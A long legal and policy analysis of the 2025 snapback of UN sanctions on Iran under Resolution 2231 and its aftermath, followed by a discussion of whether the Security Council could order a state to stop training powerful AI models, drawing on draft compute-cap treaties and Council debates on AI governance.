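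Paragraph 12, the snapback provision, restores "all of the provisions" of the six resolutions, not only the sanctions that press coverage usually mentions. The restored provisions include the demand in Resolution 1737 that Iran suspend enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025), the E3 listed the suspension among Iran's renewed obligations. If the E3 are right, Iran has again had a Charter duty to stop enriching since September 2025, after almost ten years without one.

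The legal basis for restoring the sanctions is the Council's 2015 decision, which set the conditions in advance, so the Council did not have to decide again that Iran threatened the peace. The procedure is therefore quick, but it also revives orders that the Council wrote for a much smaller programme, without any review of whether they still fit. In their letter, the E3 argue that the nine votes against continued relief show that a majority saw Iran's conduct as a threat requiring sanctions. That overstates what the vote shows. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Slovenia's delegate said he had voted against the draft to send a message that "a reset is urgently needed".

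Paragraph 12 of Resolution 2231 cancels the parts of the resolution that ended the old resolutions, but not paragraph 1, in which the Council endorses the JCPOA. The Council therefore still endorses a plan that allows enrichment to 3.67% while, in the E3's view, ordering Iran not to enrich at all. The order prevails because an endorsement neither imposes a duty nor gives permission.

### The American attempt of 2020

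The United States tried to use the procedure on 20 August 2020, more than two years after President Trump announced that it would leave the JCPOA. In a legal case that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the United States argued that its withdrawal affected only a "non-binding political arrangement" and could not change Resolution 2231, and that the resolution gave it "a fixed right to initiate snapback".

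The text offers some support for this. Paragraph 10 names the United States among the "JCPOA participants", and the resolution contains no rule on how a state stops being one. Drafters often list names to avoid later arguments about who qualifies.

But a "participant" is ordinarily someone who takes part, and the United States had stopped doing so. Its reading would also have let a government abandon the deal, reimpose its own sanctions and then use the deal's enforcement clause to end the sanctions relief that others were still giving. The Council intended the clause to protect the deal, so the American reading is hard to accept.

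Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disputed the American right to start the process, and the Council's president said that without a consensus he was not in a position to take further action. Paragraph 12 does not require a vote, so if the notice had been valid, the old resolutions would have returned after thirty days whatever the president did. Even an automatic procedure therefore depends on other governments accepting that whoever started it was entitled to do so.

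### The European notice of August 2025

The E3 had remained in the deal. In their notice, which Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025) forwarded to the Council in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*, the E3 foreign ministers wrote that each government was acting individually as a participant. If the Council had rejected one government's standing, the other two could have relied on their own.

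The notice accuses Iran of exceeding the limits on its uranium stock, its heavy water and its centrifuge research, enriching at Fordow, and ending the extra inspections. It gives the stock in May 2025 as 8,413.3 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which would be 28 times the limit of 300 kg. The excess was probably larger, because the figures appear to be weights of uranium rather than gas. The ministers say that the 408.6 kg enriched to 60% amounted to "over nine significant quantities". The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235:

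- If 408.6 kg is the weight of the uranium, it contains 245 kg of uranium-235, or 9.8 significant quantities.
- If it is the weight of the gas, it contains about 166 kg, or 6.6.

Only the first result fits the ministers' claim. The JCPOA limit of 300 kg of gas corresponds to 203 kg of uranium, so Iran held about 41 times the limit.

The E3 acted when they did because their power to restore the resolutions was about to expire. Under paragraph 8 of Resolution 2231, that resolution and the earlier ones would end on 18 October 2025. The Council had to receive a notice by about 17 September for the thirty days to end before then. In July the E3 had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran did not take up the offer.

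Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months without such conditions. The Council rejected their draft on 26 September, also by nine votes to four with two abstentions, according to the United Nations. Both camps were willing to allow more time, but the E3 would have given up their main source of pressure by accepting an extension without any Iranian steps in return. To meet the E3's conditions, Iran would have had to make concessions to governments that had just threatened it, ten weeks after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

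### Did the E3 lose the right to complain?

Russia objected before the notice arrived. It argued in an explanatory note, sent by its acting UN representative (Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 11 August 2025*), that a party cannot claim rights under an agreement while failing to fulfil its own obligations. The E3 had gone along with American sanctions and had kept European sanctions that the JCPOA required them to lift on 18 October 2023.

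This complaint has substance, because the E3 claimed in their notice to have "consistently upheld" their commitments without mentioning the sanctions they had kept. They could answer that Iran had already been exceeding the deal's limits for four years when they kept those sanctions. Russia replies that Iran exceeded the limits only because the United States had left and Europe had failed to make up for the lost trade. The order of events supports Russia, since Iran, according to official reports, kept its commitments for more than a year after Trump announced the US withdrawal.

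This does not mean that the E3 lost their standing. Paragraph 11 requires the complaining state to be a participant, but not to have kept its own commitments. Russia cites two paragraphs of the Namibia opinion for its principle, but those paragraphs concern members' duty to carry out Council decisions. The principle appears earlier in the opinion, where the International Court of Justice applied it to South Africa. South Africa had disowned its mandate altogether, whereas the E3 had not disowned the JCPOA.

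Russia's rule would also have left only Russia and China with standing to use the procedure against Iran, since Russia accuses the United States, the E3 and the European Union of violations. The Western governments are unlikely to have agreed to that in 2015.

A fairer criticism is that snapback protected only one side. If Iran broke the deal, a participant could restore binding orders against it. But if the United States broke it, Iran's remedy was to stop performing its own commitments, which then gave the E3 grounds for snapback. Iran accepted these terms, but they help explain why it regards the outcome as unjust.

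### The unfinished dispute procedure

Russia's second objection is that the E3 had to complete the JCPOA's dispute process before they could notify the Council. Under paragraph 36, a participant takes its complaint to the Joint Commission, and the ministers may then consider it. Either side can also ask a three-member advisory board for an opinion.

The E3 say that they began the deal's dispute resolution process on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator, the European Union's foreign policy chief, acknowledged this the same day. The participants then agreed to allow more time. The Joint Commission met several times that year, including once at ministerial level. In 2022 Iran twice rejected proposals to restore the deal.

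Russia denies that the process ever began. In its note, Russia says that paragraph 36 has gaps, such as no rule on when the time limits start to run, and that the participants had to fill them by consensus first. As a participant, Iran could then have blocked any complaint against itself. Russia is also inconsistent, because it says that Iran "exhausted all recourses under paragraph 36" before it began to exceed the limits in 2019, which would have been impossible if nobody could start the procedure.

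The wording of Resolution 2231 favours the E3 here too. In paragraph 10 the Council only "encourages" participants to use the JCPOA's procedures, while in paragraph 11 it "decides" what happens after a notice. The British representative told the Council that the resolution required only a participant's notification. The E3's case is most open to dispute over paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, which Russia can cite. Under that paragraph, a notice should describe the complaining state's good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process. The E3 included such a description, but five years of irregular talks were not quite the process the drafters intended, which had short deadlines.

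Russia argues that Resolution 2231 made the whole JCPOA legally binding, and that its procedures are therefore conditions for snapback. The better view is that the Council endorsed the JCPOA without making its limits binding. Russia's reading would also hurt Iran as much as the E3, because holding enriched uranium above the deal's limit would have breached the UN Charter unless the deal itself excused it.

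### Did Resolution 2231 expire?

China, Iran and Russia say that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and that the old orders ended with it. Iran's representative had told the Council in September that the resolution's timelines "are not suggestions". Read alone, paragraph 8 supports their position. But in paragraph 9 the Council decided that the termination described in paragraph 8 "shall not occur" if the old resolutions have returned under paragraph 12.

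The argument about expiry therefore depends on whether the notice was valid. If it was, the old resolutions returned three weeks before the expiry date and paragraph 8 never took effect. If it was not, nothing prevented the expiry, and Iran has no duty under any of the six resolutions. Iran's claim in its June 2026 letter to the IAEA, that Resolution 2231 terminated its obligations, depends on the notice being invalid.

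Russia also objects that the restored measures would last indefinitely because Resolution 2231 has no provision for lifting them again. This overlooks the exit clause of Resolution 1737, which was restored along with the other measures. The objection still has practical force, because relief under that clause would probably need a new Council decision. A permanent member could therefore use its veto first to end Iran's relief and then to prevent Iran from regaining it.

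The E3 have the better case on the text. They were participants, they stated the belief required by paragraph 11, and the Council did not adopt a resolution to continue the relief. The Council also treated the notice as effective when its president submitted the draft and put it to the vote. But no court has ruled on the matter, and two permanent members have acted on the opposite view.

### An order without a working committee

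The UN Secretariat sent member states the notifications needed to re-establish the sanctions and put the lists of sanctioned people and companies back online. But China and Russia challenged the revival of the Council's sanctions committee and the appointment of a new expert panel. Before the sanctions returned, Security Council Report (2025) had relayed a warning from analysts that the two countries might do this.

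The committee works by consensus, and China and Russia say it does not exist. By March 2026 it had held no meetings, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It had received nine requests to release frozen assets and objected to none of them, while China and Russia wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee. They also blocked its report to the Council. Because the Council usually agrees on the chairs of all its subsidiary bodies together, the dispute over the Iran committee also kept it from appointing chairs for the others.

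On 12 March the United States, as Council president, called a meeting on the committee's work anyway. Russia objected that the subject was no longer on the Council's agenda and demanded a vote. The Council adopted the agenda by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. China and Russia could not veto the decision because the Charter allows no veto on procedural questions. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that Liberia's representative said his vote reflected "fidelity to the Charter", not political alignment. The vote shows that most members regard the subject as still before the Council, but it could not appoint a chair for the committee. When the Council met on the subject again on 9 June, Russia opened with the same objection, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026).

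The expert panel never started work. In April China and Russia rejected eight candidates proposed by the Secretariat, according to diplomats quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On 17 September the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate, which was due to end on 26 September, for a year. The draft won 11 votes, with Pakistan and Somalia again abstaining, but China and Russia vetoed it. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia's delegation repeated that the Council had "concluded its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue".

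The British ambassador replied that the sanctions remained "binding on each and every UN member state". The veto could not end them because they do not depend on the panel, though the earlier panel had helped governments enforce them. The American representative argued that a new panel would have exposed prohibited defence cooperation between Iran and its partners, and Britain accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones. By these accounts, Russia was protecting itself as well as Iran.

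The Siasat Daily (2026) reports that France would study how to ensure enforcement, and mentions a monitoring team of willing governments as one possibility. Countries set up such a team after Russia ended UN expert monitoring of North Korea in 2024. A similar team for Iran could collect much of the same evidence as UN experts, but governments that distrust its members would give its reports less weight.

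The 2015 drafters ensured that a veto could not block the return of the Council's orders, but they did not give the bodies that supervise those orders the same protection. They could have provided that the committee would resume under the Council's rotating president until members agreed on a chair, and that the panel's mandate would continue until the Council voted to end it. Russia and China might have resisted such terms, but they had less reason to do so in 2015, when everyone hoped the procedure would never be used.

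### The second referral

The IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding of June 2025. In 2005 and 2006 the same two steps took a little over four months. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China had both voted in favour in 2006, which was a sign to Iran that the Council might act. This time they signed a joint statement with Iran saying that the referral "lacks a legal basis". The Arms Control Association considers action by the Council unlikely.

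The referral adds little to Iran's legal duties if the old resolutions are back in force, but it may still help the E3's case politically. Russia argues that those resolutions are obsolete because the IAEA closed the questions behind them in 2015. But the new referral concerns Iran's present refusal to account for its nuclear material, an issue that is still open.

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, answered that giving inspectors safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible". This is a reasonable objection to visiting the plants, which may be unstable or contaminated. It does not explain why Iran has also not provided updated reports on its nuclear material, which it could write without sending anyone inside. President Masoud Pezeshkian said later that month that Iran would accept verification, which its safeguards agreement already requires, but only as part of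 a diplomatic agreement.

### Bombing and the missing uranium

The Council authorised neither the strikes of June 2025 nor the war that began on 28 February 2026. The June strikes could not have enforced the suspension order, because the order was not in effect at the time. In the E3's view, the order was back in effect by February 2026, but none of the restored resolutions permits the use of force.

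On 11 March the Council responded to the war by adopting Resolution 2817, by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution condemned Iran's retaliatory strikes on Gulf states and Jordan and determined that they were a serious threat to international peace and security, but it did not address enrichment. The Council has never made so explicit a finding about Iran's nuclear programme. Because the new finding concerns only the strikes, it does not supply the one missing from Resolution 1696.

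The main consequence of the attacks for the suspension order was the loss of inspection. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after June 2025 and has since allowed only periodic visits to undamaged sites such as Bushehr. The agency has been unable to verify what happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. If enriched further, that would be enough for eleven weapons under the assumptions used earlier.

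Making 25 kg of 90% uranium takes about 1,350 SWU from a stock at 3.5%, but only about 102 SWU from a stock at 60%. A group of 164 centrifuges, the number Iran had when the Council adopted Resolution 1696, could make that amount from the 60% stock in roughly eight months at 2013 output per machine. Iran's newer models are faster. A workshop much smaller than Natanz or Fordow would therefore be enough for this enrichment, though the eight months exclude the time needed to set up the machines and build the weapon.

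The order fits this situation badly. The Council's six resolutions required Iran to stop enriching uranium but did not require it to give up what it had already enriched, because Iran had almost none in 2006. The exit clause also fits badly, because it requires the IAEA to verify the suspension. Iran could not meet that condition while it kept inspectors out, even if the bombing had stopped every centrifuge.

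Russia or another JCPOA participant could argue that Resolution 2231 allows it to take Iran's 60% uranium without a new resolution. The restored sanctions bar Iran from exporting sensitive nuclear items, but paragraph 21 exempts dealings directly related to the export of its enriched uranium above 300 kg in return for natural uranium, and paragraph 24 keeps that exemption in force after snapback. The exchange would have to follow the JCPOA strictly, and the supplier would have to notify the sanctions committee ten days in advance. Giving that notice would be awkward for a government that says the committee does not exist.

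### Where the talks stand

Iran and the United States communicated through mediators at the UN in September 2026. CNA's *First US-Iran talks in months raise hopes for progress despite no concessions* (2026) described these as their first talks in months. By early October, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, had ruled out giving up enrichment, according to Radio Farda's *عراقچی:‌ مشغول بررسی دیدگاه آمریکایی‌ها هستیم؛ اسلامی*.

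In November the talks stalled over the stock of enriched uranium, and the mediators warned of renewed fighting, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi named Qatar and Pakistan as the mediators. He said that some of their several proposals for the 60% uranium were worth studying, but that Iran's basic position had not changed (Lebanon24, *عراقجي*). Press reports that month described a proposal to let Iran enrich to 3.67%, the JCPOA's old limit. A denial followed, so the reports are poor evidence of what either government would accept.

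At the end of November Araghchi said there were no new developments. Under Iran's current offer, which he calls the "two-day plan", the United States would ease tensions, lift its naval blockade and remove sanctions, and Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz to commercial shipping within 48 hours. The terms reported in Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi* do not mention enrichment. Araghchi suggested the plan could open the way to negotiations on a final agreement. According to Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي*, Trump said he did not expect Iran to make a deal, and that any further American strike would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz.

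Any agreement that lets Iran enrich, even to 3.67%, would again raise the question Heller asked in 2013. Governments that regard the suspension order as binding hold that only the Council can lift it. Russia and China might object to a resolution that "terminates" orders they consider no longer in force, since voting for it could imply that the E3 had been right. The Council could avoid this by deciding that the six resolutions "do not apply", without stating when they stopped applying. Iran would probably also want a promise that no single government could bring the resolutions back again, which the United States and the E3 would be reluctant to give.

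## Applying the procedure to AI: could the Council override a claimed right to develop it?

If the Council ordered a state to stop developing an artificial intelligence (AI) model, that state could not cite a clause like Article IV of the NPT, because no treaty recognises a right to develop AI. Governments that resist outside limits make more general claims, and none of these would be likely to defeat a valid order under Article 25 of the UN Charter.

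### What states claim instead of a treaty right

The simplest claim a state could make is sovereign freedom. Under the Lotus principle, a state may build any AI model that international law does not forbid, and no general rule limits how powerful a model may be. This freedom is wider than the Article IV right in one way, because it is not limited to peaceful purposes. It is a good answer to a foreign government that merely disapproves. But a valid Council decision would override it, as with Iran's freedom to enrich.

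A developing country might invoke the right to development, which the General Assembly proclaimed in 1986 as an "inalienable human right". The vote was 146 to 1, with the United States opposed and eight abstentions. Article IV also calls its right "inalienable", but the declaration is not binding, and it gives the right to individuals and peoples. A government speaking for its people would still have to explain why their development required this particular model, when they could use a smaller one or pay for access to a foreign one.

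Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights binds the treaty's parties to respect the freedom of scientific research, and recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. An order to stop research could conflict with the obligation to respect that freedom, in which case Article 103 of the UN Charter would determine which obligation prevails. But the covenant allows limits that promote the general welfare, which would make a conflict less likely.

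Many governments care most about access to technology. On 24 November 2026 India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, told the Council that states must address the "technology denial" caused by export controls and licensing, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). He wanted cooperation to take account of national priorities and developmental needs, but in the reported remarks he did not claim a legal right to the technology. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding, Chinese-sponsored resolution calling for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI.

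Trade law offers a firmer basis for such a claim. Members of the World Trade Organization generally may not ban exports or discriminate between trading partners, and China filed a complaint there in December 2022 against American controls on advanced chips. But the main treaty on trade in goods has an exception for action that members take under their UN Charter obligations to maintain peace. A government that banned chip exports because the Council had ordered an embargo could rely on this exception without needing Article 103.

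The lack of an AI treaty also makes it harder to justify an order. Iran had broken reporting duties it had accepted, so the IAEA Board could find it in non-compliance. A state that trains a powerful model today may have broken no international rule, so the Council would have to rely on the danger alone.

### What an AI treaty would change

An AI treaty would probably regulate training, in which computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its performance. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

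Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, AI far better than people at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposes a moratorium on dangerous AI development and takes some principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

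The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues protects peaceful uses by letting parties train small models without oversight and encouraging research on applications such as medical diagnosis. It also avoids the argument about intent that arose in the Iranian case, because any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, whatever the developer says. A state that has not joined could reject that presumption, because a treaty binds only its parties.

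Negotiators might add a clause like Article IV to an AI treaty to attract more members. The clause would not protect the right from the Council either, but a state resisting an order could cite it to make Coffey's and Joyner's argument that the right predates the treaty. If the clause also obliged parties to share chips or models, Article 103 would give a Council embargo priority over that obligation.

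The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for such a clause than the NPT. It gives parties a right to develop and produce chemicals for purposes it does not prohibit, and it requires its governing conference to bring particularly grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. An AI treaty could similarly define peaceful use as training within its limits and under inspection. It could also name the body that decides whether a party has met those conditions, and state that the clause does not affect Council decisions.

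### A country outside the agreement trains a large model

Suppose that the limits drafted by Scher and colleagues are in force, and that Arcadia, an imaginary country, has not joined. It trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. The draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips run at half that speed, training takes the following times:

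| Chips | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, the largest group allowed without monitoring | 146 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 1,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 234 days |
| 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

With 10,000 chips, Arcadia would finish training its model in 23 days. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost roughly $310 million, which many governments could afford. The Council issued its first order to Iran ten months after the IAEA Board's finding. If it were as slow with Arcadia, the model would be finished before it acted. To act in time, the Council would have to respond when Arcadia assembled the chips, before it knew what Arcadia meant to train.

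Any UN member could bring the matter to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter, and the Secretary-General could do so under Article 99. The treaty's technical body could also report, but it would have little evidence because Arcadia has not declared its chips or accepted inspectors. The draft lets parties seek a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, but Arcadia has never agreed to allow such inspections. The case would therefore depend on chip sales, electricity use, satellite images, informers and intelligence.

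Much of that intelligence would probably come from the United States and China, which compete with everyone else in AI. Other members would have good reason to want an independent assessment, especially after the intelligence errors about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The Council could ask the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, to examine the material. The panel could judge whether the evidence was plausible, but it is a scientific body with no inspectors to send to Arcadia.

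The Council would have to determine that Arcadia's training run threatened the peace, and the run's size is weak evidence of danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and that they chose to limit computation partly because it is easy to measure. They also estimate that DeepSeek-R1, from China, and gpt-oss-120B, from the United States, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Both models exceed the limit, and anyone can download them. Arcadia could fairly ask why its model threatened the peace if those did not.

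The Council would have the strongest case if independent testers found that the model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computer networks, because it could then name a specific danger. It would not need to show that Arcadia had hostile intentions. In 2014 the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, though no government had intended the outbreak.

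Without a test, the Council would have to base its order on Arcadia's refusal to allow one, and lost confidence would again be the standard. Unlike Iran, Arcadia could submit its model to an agreed set of tests, and the Council could promise in advance to end the order if the model passed.

The order itself should cover the finished model as well as the training. The resolutions on Iran required it to stop enriching but did not cover the uranium it later accumulated. Trained weights are even harder to deal with, because Arcadia could copy them in minutes. A sensible order would require Arcadia to:

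- pause all training runs above the limit
- keep the weights at a named site, without publishing or transferring them
- run the model only for testing
- preserve the records of how it trained the model

A ban on all AI research would be much harder to police and would stop harmless work. But Scher and colleagues argue that a long halt must restrict some research. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years, a model as capable as today's 10^24 FLOP model would need only 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in 54 days instead of four years. The argument is strong for a halt lasting years, but for a six-month suspension it would be enough to limit training and review the computation threshold before each renewal.

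The length of the suspension also matters for Arcadia's legal case. Scher and colleagues envisage a halt of "potentially decades", until experts agree on reliable ways to make superintelligence safe. If the Council adopted that condition, the measure would be a suspension in name only, because Arcadia would have to wait for the solution to a scientific problem that it might be unable to solve itself. An order that lapsed unless the Council renewed it would be much easier to defend as a provisional measure under Article 40.

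No organisation currently has the IAEA's role for AI. The Council could assign inspections to the treaty's technical body or create its own inspectorate, as it did for Iraq in 1991, and order Arcadia to admit the inspectors. They could seal the chips, check that the data centre was drawing no power for them, or rerun part of a declared computation to see whether the result matched. They could not confirm that nobody had taken away a copy of the weights, so verifying that part of the order would depend on intelligence and on Arcadia's own staff.

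Arcadia would also worry about espionage. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US spies had worked among the UN inspectors in Iraq, and people inspecting AI projects might see commercially valuable code. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China. If the Council ordered an inspection, it would be better to choose inspectors from other countries and let them report only whether Arcadia had complied.

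If Arcadia refused, the Council could use Article 41 to ban AI chip sales to it. Parties to the draft treaty would already be refusing to sell chips to non-parties, so the ban would mainly affect sales by other UN members. The Council could also stop foreign companies from renting computing power to Arcadia over the internet.

### Laws for every state: Resolutions 1373 and 1540

The Council might prefer to set rules for all states before any of them trained a dangerous model. It has done something similar twice, first on 28 September 2001, when it adopted Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII after the attacks on New York and Washington. The resolution required every state to criminalise fundraising for terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven, and report on its progress within 90 days. Many of these duties came from a treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had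 ratified.

In Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, the Council addressed the danger that terrorists or smugglers might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It ordered all states to outlaw the acquisition of such weapons by "non-State actors" and to control related materials, borders and exports. Neither resolution named a target state or set an end date for its duties, so the Council had written general law. It adopted both unanimously.

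The Council could follow the same pattern in a resolution on AI, requiring every government to register large groups of AI chips, license training runs above a limit and report serious accidents. Arcadia would then have a duty to license its model even though it had never joined the treaty, and if it failed to do so, other states could document the breach.

Critics doubt that the Council may legislate in this way. In the debate before Resolution 1540, Pakistan, then an elected member, argued that fifteen states should not make law for the rest of the world. India, which had no seat, refused to accept outside rules on matters for its own parliament. States normally take on new duties by negotiating and ratifying treaties, and they can refuse. In 1995, the Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges remarked that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense. On the critics' view, Chapter VII lets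 the Council respond to a particular crisis, and this emergency power should end once the crisis has passed.

The Charter does not state that limit. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", and in both resolutions the Council identified a general danger as such a threat. Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540 despite its objection, and governments have since changed their laws and sent reports to the Council's committees. This practice gives the Council a good argument that it can legislate in an emergency, though most states can still object that they had no vote.

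AI would be a harder case than terrorism or weapons. Most states already condemned the conduct that the two resolutions banned, whereas training AI models is ordinary business for some of the world's largest companies. Resolution 1540 also does not change the rights and obligations of parties to the NPT and the chemical and biological weapons conventions, which reassured states with civilian industries. It defines non-state actors as those acting without a state's lawful authority, so a company that trains models with its government's permission falls outside the definition.

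Resolution 1540 already covers one part of the AI problem, because it requires states to prohibit non-state actors from developing biological weapons with any tools, including AI. Without creating a new duty, the Council could ask governments how they apply this one to AI services. But even modest wording might take some negotiation. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that members had tense talks over the language on technology in a statement on terrorism for the 25th anniversary of the September 2001 attacks.

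### What states and companies told the Council

The Council held its first meeting on the risks of AI in July 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said the few large companies leading AI development could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems, as Lederer (2023) reported in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*. He asked governments to develop ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and flaws. China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor people.

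Disagreement about who should govern AI continued at later meetings. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* notes tension over regulation between the United States, China and Russia in December 2024. In September 2025, South Korea's president chaired a debate whose stated aims included considering the Council's role, according to the United Nations. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that speakers disagreed over whether to centralise governance or leave it to national rules.

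On 23 September 2026 the heads of three AI companies addressed the Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most specific requests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He asked for common standards for testing models, better verification, a system for reporting serious incidents, and agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, defended open models, saying they help people protect themselves against cyber-attacks. If he is right, an order not to publish model weights would harm security in some ways as well as help it.

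In the press accounts of the meeting, none of the three, and none of the governments, asked the Council to order a state to stop training AI. Britain said that protecting the public could not be left to companies, and France wanted an international framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing good practice. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

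Latvia, which presided over the Council in November, said it did not intend to write global rules for AI, a task for the General Assembly (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*). That position does not rule out an order against a particular threat, but it suggests little support for imposing general rules on all states, as Resolution 1373 did. Latvia and Greece also set up an informal group of experts on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November.

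Six days later Secretary-General António Guterres urged the Council to help reach agreement on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods of verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted states to work towards a framework with "credible and independent oversight". Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) page on the November debate reports that about 100 countries had failed in Geneva the week before to start negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. A treaty limiting civilian AI would affect far more money and many more companies than an agreement on those weapons.

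### When the developers hold the vetoes

Arcadia is a convenient example because it has no veto. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and either government could block an order against its own companies. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes on orders under Chapter VII. A permanent member could also protect an ally, so the Council could act only against a country that all five permanent members were willing to let it restrain.

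This is a harder problem than the one the Council faced with Iran. Stopping Iran's centrifuges would have dealt with the programme that worried the sponsors. If the danger comes from the most capable AI models, an order against Arcadia would not address the main source of it, and might increase the lead of the companies that worry people most.

Supporters of an AI agreement answer that the two powers could restrain themselves and then everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. If these estimates are right, each power has a reason to want both the other and Arcadia bound. Before their leaders met in September 2026, the two governments discussed notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Such notification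 is far from a halt, though Scher and colleagues would also begin with measures to build confidence.

Scher and colleagues' draft gives the United States and China control of the agreement. Both sit on its Executive Council, initially as the only members, and each can veto its decisions. The commentary mentions the UN Security Council's permanent members as examples of states that would join only if the agreement suited their interests. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP, wherever a party conducts it. Scher and colleagues justify the two countries' control by their power and by the need to decide quickly. They expect other countries to join for security and access to chips, and would sanction those that refused.

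Many governments would see this as a cartel. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes the irony that a Council whose permanent membership still reflects 1945 is debating AI. India wants new permanent seats, and its complaint about technology denial applies to a treaty that withholds chips from outsiders. Guterres said in November that the concentration of power in a few countries and companies should worry everyone, according to Javan Online, an Iranian news site. Altman had told the Council that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief to justify almost anything (Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks* (2026)), and two governments could make the same claim together.

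Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestrained race would be worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. Their draft is also fairer than the NPT in an important respect, since it applies the same training limits to the United States and China as to other parties, while the NPT let five states keep nuclear weapons.

The equality is incomplete, though. The draft lets countries keep using models they trained before it took effect, even models that exceed the limit. Like the NPT's 1967 cut-off date, this would favour those who got there first, because American and Chinese companies would keep their best models while newcomers could not train equivalents. A challenge inspection also needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. Each could still use its own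 intelligence to monitor the other, but Arcadia would have to trust them both.

If the two powers took such a plan to the Security Council, they would have to avoid a veto by France, Russia or the United Kingdom and win over at least four elected members. Those countries could ask for guaranteed access to the existing models, seats on the Executive Council, and inspections in California and Beijing on the same terms that the Council meant to impose on Arcadia. Without such inspections, Arcadia could complain of unequal treatment, as Iran did, but with more justification, because the states restraining it would also be its main competitors.
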